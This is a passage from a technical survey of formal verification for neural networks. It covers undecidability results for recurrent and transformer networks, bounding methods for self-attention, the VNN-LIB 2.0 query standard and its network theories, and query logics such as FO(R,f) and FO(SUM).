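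Lu's thesis *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems* (2025) uses a neural network verifier to solve SMT problems, instead of using an SMT solver to verify networks. It translates problems with products of variables into queries about specially built networks and gives them to the verifier α,β-CROWN. The thesis demonstrates the method on illustrative cases, so it does not establish that the method is faster than a general solver.

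### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. For sequences of a fixed length, copying the network once for each step gives an ordinary feed-forward network. Often the length is not fixed, and then the basic question is whether the network accepts any sequence at all. Bollig's notes call this the emptiness problem and prove it undecidable.

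The problem is undecidable even for ReLU units and rational weights, as one can show with the *Post correspondence problem*, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. An instance is a finite set of tiles, each with one word on the top and one on the bottom. The task is to determine whether some sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word on both rows. For example:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
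|---|---|---|
| A | a | ab |
| B | ba | a |

The sequence A, B spells "aba" on both rows.

A recurrent network can store the two words as numbers p and q. Write a as the digit 1 and b as the digit 2, and read each word as the digits after the point in base 3, so that "ba" is 2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9. Different words then give different numbers. At each step the input says which tile comes next, with tA = 1 for tile A and tB = 1 for tile B, and the other one 0. The network puts the new tile in front of the words it already has:

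new p = ReLU(1/3 + p/3 − (1 − tA)) + ReLU(7/9 + p/9 − (1 − tB))

new q = ReLU(5/9 + q/9 − (1 − tA)) + ReLU(1/3 + q/3 − (1 − tB))

The unit for the unchosen tile has a negative input and returns 0. Starting from p = q = 0, the network reads B and computes p = 7/9 and q = 1/3. Then it reads A and computes p = q = 16/27. Equal positive values mean the rows match, so the network accepts the sequence. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore solve Post's problem.

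The construction stores arbitrarily long words in two numbers, so it needs unlimited precision. A network with machine numbers has only finitely many states, so a program can in principle list all the states the network can reach.

### Transformers

A *transformer* processes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or word fragment). Its central operation, *self-attention*, gives each pair of positions a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns a weighted sum of vectors. The score is an inner product of two vectors that both depend on the input. A verification query therefore contains products of variables as well as exponentials, and even without softmax, the products would require Tarski's theory instead of LRA.

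In 2024, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied whether a transformer encoder, which reads a sequence and classifies it, accepts at least one input. They proved that this problem is undecidable for the encoders theorists usually study. It becomes decidable with fixed-width numbers, as it does for recurrent networks, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a program able to guess can solve in exponential time.

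Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, showed that a one-layer transformer of the kind that generates text is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network. They used this equivalence to certify robustness to attacks that may change a text's length, for instance by inserting words.

Verifiers for transformers mostly work with fixed lengths and sound bounds. Intervals lose too much when the same input affects both factors of a product, so several methods use *zonotopes* instead. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie in fixed ranges. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives this example, where each ε can be taken to lie between −1 and 1:

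x1 = 1 − ε1/2 − ε3/2, x2 = 1 + ε1/2 + ε2/2.

The values x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 2, so intervals put x1 + x2 between 0 and 4. In the zonotope, ε1 cancels and the sum lies between 1 and 3. The product x1·x2 equals 1 + ε2/2 − ε3/2 plus a quadratic part that lies between −1 and 1/4. Replacing the quadratic part with a new unknown keeps the result a zonotope and puts the product between −1 and 9/4. The upper limit is exact, whereas intervals give 4, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 that intervals give. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to other ways of measuring a change in the input.

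An alternative is to bound products with linear functions. If x and y lie between 0 and 2, then x·y ≥ 0 and x·y ≥ 2·x + 2·y − 4, and any weighted average of the two right-hand sides is also a valid lower bound. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) developed two families of adjustable bounds for the products in self-attention, one of which interpolates between earlier bounds. Both made it possible to verify many robustness queries that existing methods could not, and the bounds improved more on deeper networks.

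*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to show that its most likely next token stays the same under small changes. Directly bounding the scores of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method checks the 20 strongest candidates and covers the rest with a Lipschitz bound. It estimates part of that bound from samples and doubles the estimate for safety. A larger value could still occur between samples, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

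*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids the difficult functions by changing the network. It starts with a model of GPT-2's size, extracts a small circuit that handles quotation marks, and replaces the learned attention scores with a fixed program, which leaves no products of computed scores. Checking the circuit on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, and it was robust to changes of 0.01 around each one. The guarantee holds for the simplified circuit on those prompts, not for the original model.

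## A formal meaning for queries, 2019 to 2026

Since 2021 the organisers of the yearly competition have stated each query in two files. One is an ONNX file with the network, and the other is a list of assertions in VNN-LIB, a format that began as a subset of the SMT-LIB language. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, Query A (can the running example's output exceed 1 if both inputs lie between 0 and 1?) is five lines long:

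```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 1.0))
```

By convention, variables whose names begin with X are the network's inputs and those whose names begin with Y are its outputs, but nothing in the file connects them. If we declare the three variables and give these lines to an ordinary SMT solver, it returns "satisfiable", for instance with X0 = 0, X1 = 0 and Y0 = 2. The query gets its intended meaning only when a verifier reads the ONNX file and adds the equation for the output. SMT-LIB queries avoid this problem because each one contains the whole formula.

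### What version 1.0 left open

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that the parsers accepted slightly different languages.

It also had no way to specify which number system a query used. For inputs between 1/2 and 1, the output of y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24 can fall below 1/2 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic but not over the reals, so a query asking whether it can fall below 1/2 is satisfiable in the first case and unsatisfiable in the second.

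A version 1.0 query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of one network, people first merged the ONNX files into one larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file does not identify which parts are copies, so the verifier cannot reuse bounds from one copy in another. They also note that nobody deploys the merged file that the verifier checks.

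The ONNX file did not have an exact meaning either. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the ONNX documentation for convolution, the main operation in image classifiers, which states only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". A *tensor* is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The documentation refers readers to other software, such as NumPy and PyTorch, for details of several operators.

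Without a definition of what a query means, nobody can prove the correctness of a verifier, a program that generates queries, or the steps that simplify a query before the search starts.

### Network theories

The designers of VNN-LIB deliberately kept the query and the network in separate files, so that people verify the network file they run. The meaning of a query therefore depends on ONNX, which changes with every release and has no formal semantics. The simplest remedy would be to put the network into the query, as SMT-LIB does. A working group formed in 2024 to define a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

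Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, deals with this through a *network theory*. This is a list of what any network format must supply before a query about its networks has a meaning:

- element types, such as float32 and int32, and the set of numbers that each one stands for
- a representation of tensors, and the mathematical array that each one stands for
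- a representation of networks, with a way to refer to the output of any node inside them
- typing judgements, which determine whether a constant belongs to an element type, whether a tensor or network has a given type, whether a network contains a certain node, and whether two networks are isomorphic
- the meaning of the arithmetic operations and comparisons
- a function that maps a network file and one of its outputs to the mathematical function that the network computes for that output.

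The standard defines everything else in terms of these items. It corresponds to classical logic as follows:

| Classical logic | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|
| function symbols in the signature | the networks that the query declares, and the arithmetic operations |
| domain | the sets of numbers for the element types |
| meaning of each function symbol | the network file for a declared network, and the network theory for arithmetic |
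| value of each free variable | the input tensors that the solver searches for |

A declared network is a function symbol, and the ONNX file supplies its interpretation. A query's meaning is a function from network files to truth values, which returns "true" if some input tensors make every assertion true. The network determines the outputs from the inputs, so outputs are not free variables, and a solver that answers "satisfiable" returns only the inputs.

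A theory in the classical sense can allow several interpretations, as the SMT-LIB theory of reals does for 1/0, whereas a network theory assigns exactly one function to each file. It therefore cannot leave the order of additions open, although ONNX does. If two devices add in different orders, each needs its own network theory.

Each version of ONNX's operator set gets its own network theory. A solver reads the version from the network file, so VNN-LIB does not need a new release whenever ONNX adds a number type. For ONNX, the last item on the list is still missing because its operators have no formal definition. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives queries an exact meaning only if someone supplies that definition.

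### The running example in version 2.0

After a line that gives the version of the standard, Query A now begins with a declaration of the network:

```
(declare-network maxnet
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The numbers in square brackets after a type give the tensor's shape. The names in the query do not have to match those in the ONNX file, so the query still works if someone exports the network again with different names. A type checker can reject many mistakes before a solver runs. For example, it rejects X[2] when X has shape [2], because the only elements are X[0] and X[1]. It also rejects comparisons between values of different types, even when a conversion would lose no information.

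With the type float32, the query is about 32-bit inputs and arithmetic, and it is still unsatisfiable. If x1 is at most x2, the output is x2. Otherwise, rounding raises x1 − x2 by at most 2^−25, so adding x2 gives at most 1 + 2^−25 before rounding. The next 32-bit number above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, so the sum rounds to at most 1.

Most verifiers cannot make this argument, because they reason about real numbers. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them, so the standard adds a type, real, which a query must use everywhere or not at all. A user who writes "real" lets the solver ignore rounding and accepts that its answer may be wrong for the program that runs. For the network y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24, the query is satisfiable in float32 but unsatisfiable in the reals.

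Roy and colleagues handle real-valued queries by constructing a second network theory from any network theory and a function that maps each network file to a function on the reals. The second theory's only element type is real, and the rest of the standard applies to it unchanged.

A query in version 2.0 can still be very long. Each comparison is between single numbers, so the input box around one 28 by 28 pixel image takes 1,568 comparisons. The user must also negate the property by hand, because assertions contain no quantifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that remove this work. The user writes "for all images within this distance" once and attaches a data set, and a compiler generates the queries. Proving such a compiler correct requires a formal meaning for VNN-LIB.

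### Queries about several networks

Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. For example, this query describes a case in which raising x1 lowers the running example's output, which would violate monotonicity:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
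(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line "equal-to f" requires f and g to be the same file, so the solver may transfer bounds from one copy to the other. The "isomorphic-to" declaration is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Isomorphic networks may also use different number types, as when one is a quantised version of the other, but the type rules then forbid comparing their values directly. If the quantised network returns 8-bit integers and the original returns 32-bit floating-point numbers, one can compare their outputs only in a real-valued query, which ignores the rounding that quantisation introduces.

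A query can also constrain values inside a network. It then has to use the name of the node in the ONNX file, so it may stop working when someone exports the network again.

### Checking the standard and using it

Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions as well as proofs. Agda accepts a definition of what queries mean only if it covers every well-typed query, which exposes gaps that readers of an English text can miss. The formalisation could support proofs about solvers and compilers, but it does not show that any existing tool follows the standard. A separate parser and type checker in C++ is available for practical use.

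Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 query. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could read most of these queries and used the version 1.0 files when a query contained a construct they did not support. Some benchmarks in a second track existed only in version 2.0, and the organisers want to use only that version from 2027.

Solver developers can implement the standard gradually. Its command-line interface lets a tool report, for instance, that it accepts only queries about a single network. Proposals for later versions include a common format for proof certificates.

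### Queries with quantifiers

Each VNN-LIB query is about whether some input exists, so it cannot express "for every output there is an input that produces it". Database researchers have studied a more expressive language, FO(R, f), which is first-order logic over the real numbers with an additional function symbol f for the network. In FO(R, f) the property is

∀y ∃x1 ∃x2. f(x1, x2) = y.

It is true of the running example, since one can choose x1 = x2 = y.

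Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, show that the language also covers many kinds of explanation. Suppose a network refuses someone credit, and the applicant wants to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. If a is the application and approval requires a score of at least 1/2, the answer is any x for which

f(x) ≥ 1/2 ∧ ∀x′. (f(x′) ≥ 1/2 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(x′, a)).

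Here d is the sum of the absolute differences between the inputs, which LRA can express. In the running example with a = (0.2, 0.1), the only answer is x = (0.5, 0.1). If the condition were > 1/2 instead of ≥ 1/2, there would be no answer, because for every acceptable input there is another slightly closer to a.

If f is a ReLU network with rational weights and the rest of the statement stays within LRA, every such statement is decidable. Bollig proves this by replacing every equation f(x) = y with the network's LRA formula, which existentially quantifies the hidden values. Any decision procedure for LRA can then decide the statement. The proof allows any number of networks and any nesting of quantifiers, so it covers questions such as whether two classifiers always agree or whether a network's answer depends on the order of its inputs.

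Each input determines exactly one run of the network, so "some run on x ends in an acceptable output" and "every run on x ends in an acceptable output" are equivalent. The hidden values can therefore be quantified with whichever quantifier is already there, without making the quantifiers more complicated.

### What quantified queries cost

The translated formula contains the whole network, and decision procedures for LRA with quantifiers take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The number of variables accounts for much of this time, since each hidden unit adds at least one. A network with few inputs and few layers is easier, because its input space divides into relatively few regions on which the output is linear.

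For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, each unit changes phase along a line in the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n·(n − 1)/2 regions. For 100 units this is 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 combinations of phases. The running example has only four regions because its second and third units change phase along the same line.

Additional layers can multiply the regions. The function

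t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying t to its own output gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Ten applications need only 20 ReLUs, but the result has 1,024 linear pieces.

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) proved that depth alone can make verification hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network ever returns a nonzero value is NP-complete even if the network has only one input and one output. Earlier hardness proofs, such as those that translate logic puzzles into networks, needed more inputs for larger puzzles.

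### A logic that can see the weights

FO(R, f) treats the network as a black box, so two networks that compute the same function always satisfy the same formulas. The other logic in this research, FO(SUM), describes the network's internal structure. Its variables range over the network's units, which form the domain, and its symbols stand for the connections, weights and biases. It can also sum over all units that satisfy a condition. The network is the entire interpretation in FO(SUM), whereas in FO(R, f) it interprets only the symbol f.

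For example, one can look for units that contribute almost nothing on a given input (a1, a2). In a network with one hidden layer, the value of a hidden unit u is

value(u) = ReLU(b(u) + w(in1, u)·a1 + w(in2, u)·a2),

where b gives the bias of a unit and w the weight of a connection. The output is b(out) plus the sum of w(u, out)·value(u) over all hidden units u. A unit z is nearly useless on this input if leaving it out of the sum changes the output by less than some small ε. In the running example, the third unit is useless on the input (0.9, 0.4), where its value is 0. On (0.4, −0.9) it is not, because without it the output would be 1.3 instead of 0.4.

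The table shows which questions each logic can express about networks with a fixed number of inputs. The integral is for networks with one input.

| Question | FO(R, f) | FO(SUM), depth fixed | FO(SUM), any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output 0 when every input is 0? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the output 0 for every input? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the integral of f from 0 to 1 equal to 0? | no | yes | no |
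| Does the first hidden layer have more than a million units? | no | yes | yes |

The last column follows from a theorem in the 2024 paper. If an FO(SUM) formula has the same truth value for any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their depth, then it is true of all networks or false of all networks. This is because a fixed formula can follow connections only over a limited distance. Adding long chains of units that pass a value on unchanged keeps the formula from connecting the inputs with the output.

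FO(R, f) cannot express the integral of f because first-order logic over the reals cannot express that two finite sets of numbers have equally many members. Given two such sets, one can construct a piecewise linear function with an upward spike at each number in one set and a downward spike of equal area at each number in the other. Its integral is 0 exactly if the sets have equally many members.

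The main theorem states that, for networks with a fixed depth and number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express everything that FO(R, f) can express with linear arithmetic, including statements with nested quantifiers. This is surprising because variables in FO(SUM) range over finitely many units instead of all real numbers. The proof divides the input space into cells on which the network is linear and describes each cell by a few units, so a quantifier over real numbers becomes a quantifier over cells.

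FO(SUM) is close to SQL, the standard language for databases. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) notes that evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) formula takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Every fixed LRA property of networks with a given depth and number of inputs therefore has a polynomial-time test. The formula grows more complicated with depth and the number of inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee a fast method for image classifiers with hundreds of inputs.

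Adding recursion to FO(SUM) lets a single formula evaluate networks of any depth. If the recursion is unrestricted, a formula can square a number at every step. On a chain of d connections this produces 2^(2^d), which has too many digits to write down in polynomial time. The 2026 paper on recursion therefore forbids multiplying two values that both come from the recursion. Formulas in the restricted logic take polynomial time to evaluate, but unless P = NP, they cannot express whether a network's output is 0 for every input.

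### No symbol for a dog

All these languages describe networks through numbers, sums and comparisons, so none of them has a symbol for "this picture shows a dog". Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down a definition of that property would probably not need the network.

Adding a predicate symbol Dog to the signature does not help. The theory would have to fix whether Dog is true of each possible picture, and nobody has such a definition. If the theory does not fix this, the query "Dog(x), and the network does not answer 'dog' on x" is satisfiable for every network that gives a different answer on at least one picture, because the solver can make Dog true of that picture, even if it shows a chair.

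The usual substitute for a specification is a set of labelled examples. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation, but that these rarely have a precise definition. People therefore use small regions around the training examples, which leave out most of the relevant inputs. If a photographer takes one step to the side, almost every pixel may change by more than the region allows, although the picture still shows the same dog. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that answers "cat" for every picture is perfectly robust.

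These difficulties support a general objection to verification. People use neural networks for tasks they cannot define, and no proof can show that a network performs an undefined task. If they can define the task, as with computing a robot arm's position from its joint angles, they can write an ordinary program instead. Verification would then be possible only for tasks that do not need a neural network.

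The second half of this argument is too strong, because success is easier to define than to achieve. The requirement that two aircraft stay a certain distance apart is one inequality, but the advisories meant to achieve it filled the large table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced. The networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a formula about them directly describes the physical situation.

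The same applies to controllers in general. Their requirements often involve time, for instance that a quantity must soon fall again whenever it passes a critical threshold. One can check such a requirement over a fixed number of steps by linking copies of the network through the equations of motion, as in the search for loops in a robot's navigation system. These equations may need functions outside LRA, and researchers have built special tools for them, with their own yearly competition. The guarantee depends on how accurately the equations describe the real system.

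A narrow property can also be enough when it is a step in a larger proof. In Komendantskaya's braking example, a single inequality about the network, together with the physics, proves that the cars never collide. The hard part is then translating between the problem and the network's numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. The exact constraint is x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but the number of cases grows quickly with many such inputs. People therefore often write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97, so a counterexample may be a false alarm.

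Other properties need no definition of a dog because they compare answers. For example, a property can require a small classifier to agree with a large one on a given set of inputs, or a lending network to give the same answer regardless of the applicant's gender. Agreement with the large classifier makes the small one as reliable on that set, but it does not show that either is right.

For cameras and other sensors, a second network can define the set of inputs. Suppose a network G turns a few numbers, such as the distance and angle of a dog and the brightness of the light, into a picture. The query is whether, for some z in the permitted ranges, the classifier fails to label G(z) "dog". If both networks use ReLU, this is an LRA formula, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it by declaring two networks and equating each output of G with the corresponding input of the classifier.

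Dog then means the pictures that G can produce, which cover far more variation than a small region around one photograph. But G is a trained network, so some of its pictures may not look like dogs, and a counterexample among them would be a false alarm. The more serious risk is that there are real photographs of dogs that G cannot produce, because an "unsatisfiable" answer does not apply to them. People can only estimate how many there are by comparing G's pictures with real ones.
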